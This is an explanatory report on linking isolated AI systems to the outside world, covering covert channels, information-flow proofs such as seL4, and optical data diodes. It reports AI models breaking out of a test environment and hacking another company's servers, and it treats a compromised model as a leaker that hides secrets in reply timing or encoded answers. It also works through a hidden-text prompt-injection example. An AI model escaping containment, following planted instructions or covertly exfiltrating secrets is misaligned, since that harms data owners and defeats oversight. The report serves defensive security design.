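# Connecting an isolated AI system to the internet: formal guarantees and human-mediated transfer

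## Two AI environments and what a safe link between them would have to do

A language model is a program that answers text with text. Its weights, a very large file of numbers, store what it learned in training, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. Most people use these models over the internet, on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Some organisations run them on computers with no ordinary network connection to the outside world, because those computers hold material that must not leak, such as classified files, the weights of an unreleased model, or research that could help someone do serious harm.

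The people who use these computers still need to bring in recent papers, software updates and web pages, and to take answers out to where they do the rest of their work. The computers that hold the secrets are the isolated side. Everything that faces the internet is the outside, and a careful designer assumes that attackers can reach all of it. A bridge is anything that carries data between the two, such as a cable, a program that checks messages or a person carrying a disk. Inbound data move towards the isolated side, and outbound data leave it.

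### Who runs language models in isolation

The best-documented cases are in the US government. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. To get the model's weights across the boundary, an OpenAI representative brought them to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

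The Department of Defense has since gone much further. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, as Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published under the department's newer name, the War Department, lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle. Anthropic's models were already in use on classified systems, and the department was removing them after a dispute over contract terms. By September an under secretary said that migration was about 90% complete, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Replacing one supplier's model with another's requires bringing in a new set of weights, so even a network that never connects to the internet needs repeated large deliveries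 from outside.

Secrecy of this kind also applies inside the organization. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets* (German, 2026) describes the need-to-know rule in intelligence agencies: an analyst who covers Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese weapons. A model trained on all of an agency's files could answer questions about any of them. Contractors therefore keep the files in separate libraries and let the model look up only those the user is cleared to read. A bridge to the outside has to respect these internal divisions too, since an answer that one colleague is allowed to see may still need to be kept from the public.

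AI companies have their own secret to protect, the weights of their models. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lays some of the groundwork. The draft describes many connections in an ordinary AI data centre that isolation would cut off. Storage often takes in training data from external systems and may send models and outputs to other parties. A model may fetch documents from live databases before it answers, and software agents may retrieve and share data as they work. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale, with SL5 the highest. An operator near the top of that scale would have to give up each of these connections or find a safe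 way to keep it.

Operators of isolated sites also want to exchange data with one another. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore have built a prototype model that they train jointly, each using data it cannot easily share, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. After each round of training, the laboratories exchange updated weights, average them and begin again, so a single delivery by briefcase would not be enough.

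Restrictions also slow daily work. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could match four hours on government systems. The official was comparing it with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform, and complained that the platform offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The difference comes more from policy and missing features than from an air gap, but users of a fully isolated system would want a connection for the same reason.

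### An air gap already allows transfer

The standard definition of an "air gap" allows data to cross, despite what the term suggests. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), whose wording NIST's glossary uses, requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that any logical connection between them not be automated, so that data move "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk between computers on opposite sides of a room. USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020) gives the same definition and credits it to the glossary that the US government uses for national security systems.

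The wording may not cover radio links, because a radio link is arguably not a physical connection. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to a proposal on an industry mailing list to add the words "or wirelessly". Both versions still allow a person to carry data across on a disk. They restrict how data cross, but not what the data are or how much crosses. A person who copies a disk without reading it meets the definition as fully as one who checks every page, and malicious software has crossed air gaps on unchecked disks.

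An organisation that wants to use an isolated model therefore already has a bridge, and can choose only which kind. The bridge can be a courier with a disk, a data diode or a guard. NIST's *one-way transfer device* entry describes a data diode as a mechanism, usually hardware, that enforces a one-way flow. A guard is an automated system that inspects each message and releases, changes or blocks it. A courier may have two advantages over the automatic kinds, because a person is slower and can use judgement, but the judgement helps only if the person examines what is on the disk.

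### Outbound data threaten confidentiality, inbound data threaten integrity

Confidentiality means that secrets do not get out, and integrity means that untrusted data do not corrupt or steer what is inside. Outbound transfer puts confidentiality at risk, while inbound transfer puts integrity at risk. A measure that protects one may not protect the other. For example, a perfect one-way link into a classified network prevents secrets from leaving through it but does not stop poisoned files from entering.

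A loss of integrity can do serious harm even when no secrets leak. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, describes how researchers at the security firm Eclypsium changed a language model's answers by tampering with the server hardware it ran on. One altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home, and another greatly raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The second answer would mislead an analyst on an isolated network as easily as on an open one.

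With language models, the most common worry about inbound data is prompt injection, in which a model's input contains text that an attacker wrote to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attack works because a model receives its user's request and the documents it is to read as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from quoted text. Suppose a researcher brings in a web page for the model to summarise, and the page contains an instruction to copy the contents of the model's other files into the summary. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the researcher doesn't notice it. If the model follows the instruction and the researcher later sends the summary out, the integrity failure in the inbound data has led to a breach of confidentiality.

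Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, list prompt injection among the risks of cloud-based models and recommend air-gapped systems as the secure alternative. An air gap does address another risk they list, that a cloud provider sees every query its clients send, because the provider never receives the queries and so cannot leak them. It helps less with prompt injection, because hostile text works just as well from a disk as from a network. The attack can still happen, although the attacker no longer has a quick way to get the results.

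The two directions are also hard to separate in practice. To fetch a web page, a computer must send out the page's address, and to search, it must send out the search terms. A model that only "reads" the live internet therefore sends data out with every request.

### Covert channels and capacity

Outbound data may not look like data when it travels through a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it to. NIST's *covert channel* entry describes two cooperating parties who pass information against the system's security policy without exceeding their "access authorizations". Ordinary permission checks miss this because the sending program is allowed to read the secret and to answer messages, and it violates the policy only through the way it answers.

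The simplest case uses timing. NIST's *covert timing channel* entry describes a party that signals by changing how it uses a shared resource, so that the other party sees a change in response time. For example, a server on the isolated side that answers harmless questions from outside could wait one second before a reply to signal 0 and two seconds to signal 1. A reviewer could read every reply, find nothing wrong, and still let a secret through.

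The size of the danger depends on the channel's capacity, which is the most information it can carry, measured in bits per message or per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. If the receiver can tell apart *n* versions of a reply, the reply carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so two possible delays carry at most one bit and sixteen carry at most four. Noise, such as random network delays, lowers the capacity. Security standards already include this kind of measurement. For example, CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a NIST control under which an organisation looks for possible covert channels in a system and estimates their maximum bandwidth.

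### Four adversaries

Whether a bridge is safe depends on who is trying to defeat it. Four threat models, or sets of assumptions about the adversary, cover most of the relevant cases.

- **A careless but honest system.** Nobody means harm, but software and people make mistakes. A model quotes a classified paragraph in a summary meant for release, or an engineer mentions too much in a conference talk. Nobody has disguised the leaked material, so an inspector has a fair chance of recognising it.
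- **An outside attacker who can only send data in.** This attacker writes web pages, documents or software that someone will bring across, and controls no machine on the isolated side. The attacker can damage integrity at once, and can damage confidentiality as soon as some outbound path ends where the attacker can read it.
- **A compromised server or model on the isolated side.** Something inside now works against its owner. It can read secrets, choose its words and choose its timing, which makes it the natural sender for a covert channel.
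- **A dishonest insider.** Shirey defines an inside attack as one by an entity that has authorised access and uses it in a way nobody approved. Here the insider is a person, who can memorise a page or photograph a screen and so may not need the bridge at all.

It is realistic to assume that the server or model is compromised. Eclypsium's attack took less than a minute once the researchers had network access to certain management components. It also required some security settings to be off, and Nvidia, whose platform the researchers used, said that strong memory protections block it. The model itself can also be the problem. Ferreira (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased AI models break out of testing environment* that OpenAI models had left a test environment and hacked another company's servers.

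Insiders deserve as much attention. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND asked experts how attackers might steal the techniques behind advanced AI. The experts rated human intelligence operations and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. A bridge that relies on human review adds to this risk, because each reviewer is one more person with access to the secrets.

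### Four secrets of different size

A channel that would take millions of years to leak one secret can leak another within hours. The table shows how long four secrets would take to leak through the slow timing channel described above, assuming one bit per reply and 1,000 replies a day.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 TB | 8 × 10¹² | about 22 million years |
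| A document, 30 KB | 240,000 | 240 days |
| An encryption key | 256 | about 6 hours |
| One yes/no fact | 1 | one reply |

The size of a file is a poor guide to its value. The document in the table is about 5,000 words of plain text, enough to explain a new training method in some detail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can stay on a few secured servers, but such methods are compact and also exist in code, messages and people's memories, so they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. As an indication of the methods' value, they note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

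The key is smaller still and can be worth as much as the weights. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights needs only the 256-bit key to unlock them, and a traffic limit that would hold back a terabyte for millions of years does not protect the key. The yes/no fact, such as whether a named person is an intelligence source, is a single bit, so slowing the channel does not protect it either. Even a noisy signal that carries a fraction of a bit helps the attacker guess the answer. Full protection requires that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the fact.

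Calling a bridge "secure" therefore means little without further detail. A timing channel that poses no threat to the weights can still expose the key. A filter that catches a careless model's mistakes may miss the same material when a compromised model encodes it in the timing of its replies. Neither the cable nor the software can stop an insider who has read the document from revealing it outside work. An assessment of any bridge, automatic or human, needs to specify which guarantee it gives, for which secret, against which adversary, and which hardware, software and people must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

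## What a mathematical proof of secure information flow guarantees

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described the leaks that a bridge has to prevent. The paper considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, and the service's owner may want a copy. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing the data on. If the service does bad work, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. A compromised model on the isolated side is in the same position as Lampson's service, because it must read the secrets to be useful.

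Some leaks on Lampson's list are easy to foresee. The service can store the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. Other leaks use things that nobody built for communication. The service can encode data in its bill, since the owner gets a copy. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but does not remove it. The service can also use a timing channel by varying how heavily it loads the machine. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code will carry a message through the noise reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

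For one of the leaks, the service needs only permission to read files. Some systems prevent a program from opening a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The service opens a file for reading to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing, and records a 1 if it fails or a 0 if it succeeds. Two more files synchronize the two programs.

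Lampson rejected total isolation as impractical. It would bar the confined program from calling any other program, even for routine operating system requests, since these can also leak information. He proposed instead to list every channel and let the customer decide in advance what goes into each one. The customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity so that its load on the machine matched the customer's specification. Where that was too inefficient, the customer could accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. Lampson doubted, however, that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

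### Labels for secrecy and for trust

At about the same time, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working for the US Air Force, wrote rules that a computer could enforce. Every file and running program has a level, such as Unclassified or Secret. A program may read only files at or below its own level, and may write only to files at or above it. Without the second rule, a program with Secret clearance could copy a Secret file into an Unclassified one, either by mistake or because an attacker had written the program. Applied to a bridge, the rules let data in but not out.

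Kenneth Biba reversed the rules a few years later to protect integrity. In his model, the levels measure trust, and a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to files no more trustworthy than itself. If web pages have the lowest level of trust, a highly trusted program cannot read them, which would rule out most of what users want from an inbound link. A looser version lets the program read a page but then lowers the program's level, so it can no longer change trusted files.

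Two or three ranked levels cannot express the need-to-know rule. Dorothy Denning's 1976 model arranges labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label at or above both and a highest label at or below both. Information may flow from label A to label B only if A is at or below B, and a result computed from both takes the lowest label at or above both. If a model summarises one report labelled {Iraq} and another labelled {China}, the summary is labelled {Iraq, China}, and only an analyst with both clearances may read it. Labels can therefore rise during a computation but never fall. If a model has read the whole archive, every answer it gives has the highest label, and none may leave the system.

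*Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (Hélouët and Roumy, 2011) describes the Bell-LaPadula model as a table of who may access what, which a computer can search for chains of permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one. The search finds only the kinds of access that the designer put in the table, so it misses Lampson's file lock. If the service runs at Secret and the owner's file is Unclassified, the rules let the service read the file, but locking it still sends a bit to the owner.

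### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined security by what an observer sees, whatever path the information took, so their definition doesn't need a list of channels. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on their work, separates the model of a system, which describes what it does, from the policy, which defines the security it must provide. Verification means showing that the system satisfies the policy.

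Let *w* be any sequence of inputs to the system, some secret and some from the outside. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with every secret input deleted, and let out(*w*) be everything the outside observes when the system processes *w*. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every possible *w*,

out(*w*) = out(purge(*w*)).

For example, an outsider asks a question, someone on the isolated side loads a classified file, and the outsider asks a second question. Purging removes the file and leaves the two questions. If either reply would differ without the file, the system fails the test.

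For a program that runs once, the usual form of the test compares two secrets. With the same public input *x*, the program must give the outside the same result for every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*. This program passes:

```
read x, s
t := s * s
reply := 2 * x
```

It computes with the secret, but the reply depends only on *x*. The next program fails:

```
reply := 0
if s > x then
    reply := 1
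```

The branch leaks information about the secret *s*, even though no line copies *s* into the reply. An outsider who receives a 1 learns that *s* is larger than *x*. If the outsider can choose *x* and ask repeatedly, each question can halve the range of possible values, which is enough to find a 256-bit key after 256 questions.

Software can catch this leak before the program runs by labeling every line inside a branch at least as secret as the branch's condition. The third line then counts as secret, and the check rejects it because it writes to a public reply. The check also rejects some safe programs. If both sides of a secret branch set the reply to 1, nothing leaks, but a simple label checker still rejects the program because it sets a public reply inside that branch.

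Noninterference depends on both what a system did and what it would have done with a different secret, so nobody can establish it from one message. A reply of 0 from a program that violates noninterference looks the same as a reply of 0 from a program that always answers 0. An inspector at the boundary, human or automatic, therefore cannot give this guarantee by examining replies alone, and the evidence has to come from the design of the system that produced them.

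The result also depends on what counts as an observation. Hélouët and Roumy point out that noninterference has many versions, because each way of deciding when two systems look alike corresponds to an observer with different powers. A program that waits *s* milliseconds before answering passes if out(*w*) includes only the text of replies, but fails if it also includes arrival times. Some versions of the test ignore runs that never finish, so they pass a program that answers for some secrets and runs forever for others.

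The same formula covers integrity if untrusted inputs replace the secret ones. It then requires that deleting every web page would not change the protected part of the system. A designer can reasonably require this of the software that controls the bridge, but a model that reads web pages to answer questions cannot satisfy it, because its answers are supposed to change with what it reads.

### Permitting some answers to leave

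Outbound answers raise the same difficulty. If a model summarises a classified report and the summary goes outside, the link violates noninterference by definition, even if the summary contains nothing sensitive, because deleting the report changes the summary. When the secret is the model's weights, even a soup recipe the model writes depends on them, because different weights would have produced different words. A link that satisfies noninterference for the weights therefore cannot carry anything the model wrote.

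Sending such answers over an outbound link therefore requires declassification, a deliberate exception to the rule. A 2005 survey of the theory by Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands groups these exceptions by four things a policy can restrict.

| Restriction | Example for an outbound link | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves | Only the number of files that match a query | A compromised program changes the files so that the number encodes a secret |
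| Who decides | Only the owner of a report can release a summary | The owner approves a summary with a hidden message |
| Where release happens | Only the guard can lower a label | The guard applies a bad rule |
| When release happens | Only after a set date | The content is still unrestricted |

A policy can permit only a particular fact *f*(*s*) about a secret *s* to leave the system, such as a count or an average. Any two secrets with the same value of *f* must then produce the same observations outside. For example, if the policy releases the average salary in a department, an outside observer may learn the average and nothing more.

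The formula does not prevent an attacker from tampering with the data that go into *f*. An attacker who can first replace every salary in the file with one person's salary can read that salary from the average, even though the program releases only what the policy allows. A stronger condition, called robust declassification, requires that an attacker be unable to influence what is released or whether it is released. Prompt injection violates this condition whenever text from a web page can change a summary that is later sent out.

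Restricting where information can be released changes the definition of noninterference. Information may pass from the archive to the guard and from the guard to the outside, but not directly from the archive to the outside. Computer scientists call this intransitive noninterference, because permission for each step does not imply permission to skip the guard. A proof of it shows that every secret leaving the system went through the guard, but not that the guard made good decisions.

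*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, identifies the same limit for language-model agents. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing the policy outside it, so that the security argument holds for any model. The paper adds that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what its users meant, and calls checking this an open research problem.

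### Counting the bits instead

A designer who cannot stop all leakage can limit its amount, as Lampson suggested. Information theory provides the measure. The entropy *H* of an unknown quantity is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. If *S* is the secret and *O* is the reply that an outsider observes, the reply leaks on average

*I*(*S*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *S*),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the reply that remains once someone knows the secret. That term cannot be negative, and a reply with *n* possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ *n*. The leakage therefore cannot exceed log₂ *n* bits per message, the same limit as for a timing channel. The argument does not mention the program that chose the reply, so the limit holds for a simple script, a faulty model and a model that is trying to leak.

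Suppose a link sends one reply an hour, at a fixed time, and each reply must be one of 16 fixed messages. Each reply carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the link carries at most 96 bits a day. A compromised model could send a 256-bit key in 64 replies, which would take two days and 16 hours. The 30-kilobyte document from the earlier comparison would take 2,500 days, or almost seven years, and a terabyte of weights would take about 228 million years.

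If the model may also withhold a message, silence counts as a seventeenth reply. The limit rises to log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, and leaking the key takes 63 hours. Fixing the sending times restricts the leak much more than forbidding silence does. If the model could choose the second in each hour when it sent its reply, and the outsider could see that second, there would be 16 × 3,600 = 57,600 distinguishable replies. Each could carry almost 16 bits, and the model could leak the key in 17 hours.

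Sixteen possible replies are enough to report a test result or give a grade, but not to explain anything. An answer of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, could in principle carry 24,000 bits, or more than 90 such keys. Ordinary English carries far fewer bits, but a limit based only on counting possible messages must also count those that aren't ordinary English.

Averages can also mislead. For example, a program might send out the whole of a random 256-bit key if the key is divisible by eight, and otherwise send the number 1. An outsider then learns the whole key one time in eight, although the average leakage is only about 32 bits. Counting the possible replies reveals the danger in this case, because there are about 2²⁵³ of them, which gives a limit of about 253 bits.

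The number of possible replies also limits an attacker who gets a single guess at the secret. Seeing one of *n* possible replies can multiply the attacker's best chance of guessing correctly by at most *n*. With 16 possible replies, the chance of guessing a random 256-bit key rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to at most 1 in 2²⁵², which is still negligible. If the secret is a yes/no fact that is equally likely either way, two possible replies can be enough to raise the chance from 1/2 to certainty.

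The measure a designer needs depends on the secret. Hélouët and Roumy distinguish interference, which can happen once and reveal one thing, from a covert channel, which two cooperating parties can use repeatedly to send a message of any length. In one of their examples, a user can take a single action that another user notices, but can never signal again. This system fails noninterference and could reveal a yes/no fact, but it could not be used to copy an AI system's weights.

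### The proof for the seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of information flow for working software concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs run, what memory they can use and how they communicate. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel can divide a computer into partitions and let information pass between them only in the permitted directions. Their proof applies to the kernel's actual C code, which is 8,830 lines long, while earlier proofs of this kind applied to simplified models of a kernel.

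The researchers assumed a severe threat model, in which all software outside the kernel is malicious and works together, and the attacker knows the kernel's code and the configuration of the whole system. An operator can therefore run a complete copy of Linux inside a partition without trusting it. Under the theorem, a partition's contents can depend only on the partition itself, the kernel's fixed schedule and the partitions that the policy allows to send to it.

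The proof compares two versions of the machine that differ only in data that a given partition must not learn. Murray and colleagues showed that after any single step the two versions still look the same to that partition. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of steps. The kernel gives each partition a fixed slice of time in a fixed order, so the choice of which one runs next reveals nothing. The proof protects the contents of partitions, but a partition may still learn that others exist and how long their time slices are.

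The researchers did most of this work on a shorter, abstract description of the kernel. An earlier correctness proof had established that the C code does nothing the description rules out, but that alone does not carry security over to the code. If the description leaves a choice open, the code's choice could depend on a secret and still match the description. The team therefore had to remove every open choice whose outcome a program could see, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. Another 26 went into the security proof and two into a new scheduler. The project took 21 months and produced 27,756 lines of proof, about three for each line of C. It also relied on the earlier correctness proof, which had taken around 25 person-years.

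The work uncovered channels that surprised people who knew the kernel well. For example, seL4 deletes an object in memory when the last permission to use it disappears. A program that gives up its permission could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such permission to be kept where no partition can reach it, so that the last one never disappears. Hardware interrupts opened another channel because the kernel did not separate one partition's interrupts from another's. The proven configuration switches off all interrupts except the timer's, so programs have to check their devices at intervals instead.

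Several other assumptions limit where the result applies:

- The processor behaves as the formal model describes, and has no extra storage that the kernel fails to clear.
- The compiler, the startup code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct.
- The computer runs on a single processor, and devices cannot read or write memory directly.

The last condition alone excludes ordinary AI servers, whose graphics processors move data in and out of memory directly. The kernel is a better fit for a small computer at the boundary than for the machine that runs the model.

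Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. They also calculated sound upper limits on how long the kernel's operations can take.

The 2013 proof does not cover information leaked through timing. A program can make a system call just before its time slice ends, so that it overruns and delays the next partition by an amount that carries information. Programs can also signal through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that they share, because one program's use of it changes how quickly another can read data. Murray and colleagues argued that nobody can fully rule out such channels on modern commodity hardware, and that operators can only reduce their capacity.

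Later research has narrowed this gap. In 2019, Qian Ge and colleagues proposed that the kernel divide the shared cache between partitions, clear the processor's other temporary storage at each switch, and make every switch take the same time. Their tests showed that some processors hold state that software cannot clear. In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that such measures prevent these timing leaks in a general model of an operating system. Such proofs still depend on hardware that lets the kernel clear or divide everything that affects timing, and they do not cover physical leaks, such as those through power use.

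### Why designers verify small components

No automatic checker can decide correctly for every program whether information leaks. To see why, take any program *Q* that has no access to the secret *s*, and put it in front of a line that plainly leaks:

```
run Q
reply := s
```

The combined program leaks exactly when *Q* finishes. A perfect leak checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Such problems are called undecidable. Hélouët and Roumy note that noninterference is undecidable even for communicating automata, simple machines that exchange messages, if the observer compares their sequences of actions.

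Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every state, but even a thousand bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers work around the problem in two ways. Some accept only programs that follow strict rules, and so reject some safe ones. Others require a proof written for the particular program, and a small checker can confirm that proof. Neither approach conflicts with the theorem, because neither handles every program.

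The practical approach for a bridge is to leave the model out of the proof. In the example with 16 replies, the model can pass any output to a small program at the boundary. That program accepts a number from 1 to 16, discards everything else, and sends the matching reply on the hour. A proof that the program always does this establishes the limit of four bits an hour, provided that the model has no other way to send information out. The trusted computing base then consists of the small program, the kernel under it, the clock and the hardware. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise recommends minimal, purpose-built enforcement software, because the policy's protection depends on that software working correctly.

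Verifying the software that runs a model could instead prove that the server computes the model's output correctly and keeps different customers' queries apart. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. The software has an unusually clear specification for a large system, because a language model computes its next token, a word or piece of a word, as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Such a proof would not show that the resulting text is free of secrets, because a model that has learned to hide messages in its answers is also a well-defined function, which the server could compute correctly.

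AI has made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language account of the project, the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that the code will not crash under stated conditions. They apply to programs that run one task at a time in a simulated Linux environment. Freedom from crashes is a weaker property than noninterference, since a program can run without crashing and still send out a key.

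*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) extends verification further down the stack, from the application to a chip design ready for manufacture. Its author, a specialist in formal methods, did the work in five weeks, alone with AI. The paper does not claim that other researchers could repeat this, and it notes that making proofs easier to produce has not by itself made them easier to trust. Someone still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one. Metz makes a similar point in *Cyber Defence* about commercial software, where people must specify how a program should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it.

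Inc. Russia reported a warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, that developers who also let AI write the specifications may get a false sense of security. In the same article, Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, described spending millions of dollars on formal verification and then finding further flaws in the verified code by testing. A bridge's specification determines what information may be declassified. If it permits the release of information that should stay inside, a bridge proven to meet the specification can still release that information.

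Current projects choose their targets with these limits in mind. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an AI-assisted attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel, which two computers use to agree on keys in the WireGuard encryption software. If the attempt fails, the company plans to document where the tools or the AI fell short. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes RAND's 2026 survey of experts on the broader question of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

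RAND's report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends building such centres from minimal, purpose-built parts and using formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance. According to the report, operators could build them now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for general use.

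## Data diodes and the problem of the return path

A data diode's guarantee about information flow does not depend on software, and a person can check the essential part, the absence of a return cable, by looking. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as its formal model describes, while the corresponding assumption for a diode is that light cannot return without a cable to carry it.

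### How an optical diode works

Ordinary fibre-optic equipment joins two computers with two glass fibres, one for each direction. A light source at one end of each fibre turns electrical signals into flashes, and a sensor at the other end turns them back. An engineer can build a data diode by leaving out one of the fibres. If the diode points inward, the outside computer's light source still reaches the isolated computer's sensor, but no fibre connects the isolated computer's light source to the outside computer.

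Some fibre equipment will not transmit unless its own sensor detects light, and a data diode has no return fibre to carry light to the sender's sensor. In *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (1999), Stevens, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, describes adding a third transceiver (a unit with both a light source and a sensor) to supply that light. Gleeson and Donovan, in *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, advise keeping the extra transceiver on the sending side, or at least powering it from there, because it could otherwise become a second channel between the two networks.

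Copper cable is a worse basis for a diode than optical fibre. A copper network card can swap its sending and receiving wires automatically, so nobody can tell by looking which pins can transmit. In a two-fibre transceiver, the sending and receiving circuits are visibly separate on the board. Stevens also rules out equipment that uses a single fibre for both directions.

The guarantee then depends on two facts that an inspector can verify. No fibre runs from the receiving side's light source to the sending side's sensor, and nobody has replaced the receiving side's sensor with a part that can also emit light. If both are true, malicious software cannot send anything back over the link, even if it runs on both computers. The link therefore satisfies noninterference, and its trusted computing base contains no code.

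### Sending data to a computer that cannot answer

Most internet software depends on replies. Web pages and e-mail usually travel over TCP, a protocol in which two computers first exchange messages to set up a connection, and the sender then waits for confirmation that its data have arrived. TCP cannot work across a diode, so designers put a proxy on each side, a program that stands in for the distant computer. The sending proxy connects normally to an outside mail server or website, stores the content it receives, and sends it through the diode using UDP, a simpler protocol that needs no reply. On the isolated side, a second proxy collects the content and opens a new connection to the destination computer.

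Stevens's prototype did this for e-mail and files. Before each transfer, it sent a small packet with a serial number and the data's type, length, origin and destination. It then sent the data, followed by a packet marking the end. The receiver could detect missing data from a gap in the serial numbers, but had no way to ask for it again.

The sender therefore has to allow for losses in advance. It can send everything more than once, or send slowly enough for the receiver to keep up. It can also add an error-correcting code, extra packets computed from the original ones, so the receiver can rebuild a limited number of lost packets. A US patent, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, describes a simple scheme that sends the data twice and sets off a warning on the secured computer if both copies contain errors.

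### A diode built from $70 of parts

Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built from two fibre converters and an optical splitter, which together cost about $70. The splitter sends part of the sender's light back to the sender's sensor, so the design needs no third transceiver. Electrical tape covers the unused light source on the receiving side.

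To test the link, they repeatedly sent one gigabit (10⁹ bits) of random data and compared checksums (short codes computed from the data) from before and after the transfer. In their tests on Linux, 99.99% of packet loss occurred because the receiving program emptied its buffer too slowly and new packets overflowed it, not because of the fibre. Losses came in clusters, so a duplicate sent straight after the original could be lost too. Their program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, which keeps the two copies of each packet well apart.

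Slowing the sender sometimes made transfers less reliable. When the receiving program used a single thread to read and write packets, 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, against 99.6% with no limit. A receiver with a separate thread for writing lost nothing at 500 megabits per second. The table gives the fastest setting at which each program completed all 10,000 of its Linux transfers.

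| Program | Protection against loss | Time for one gigabit | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| lidi | Error-correcting data equal to 50% of the original | 1.61 s | 621 Mbit/s |
| pydiode | Sends everything twice | 2.35 s | 426 Mbit/s |
| Minimal test program | Speed limit only | 2.45 s | 408 Mbit/s |
| UDPcast | 32 correction packets for every 128 data packets, and a speed limit | 3.98 s | 251 Mbit/s |

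Netcat, a common tool with no protection against loss, completed only 93.89% of its transfers. UDPcast and lidi were also unreliable in their default settings.

At pydiode's speed, a terabyte of model weights would cross in a little over five hours. No failures in 10,000 attempts is good evidence of reliability, but the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A terabyte takes 8,000 one-gigabit transfers, so at that rate two or three might fail. To guard against this, an operator can split the file into one-gigabit pieces, give each its own checksum, and send the whole file again the next night. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one piece fails both times is below 1 in 1,000.

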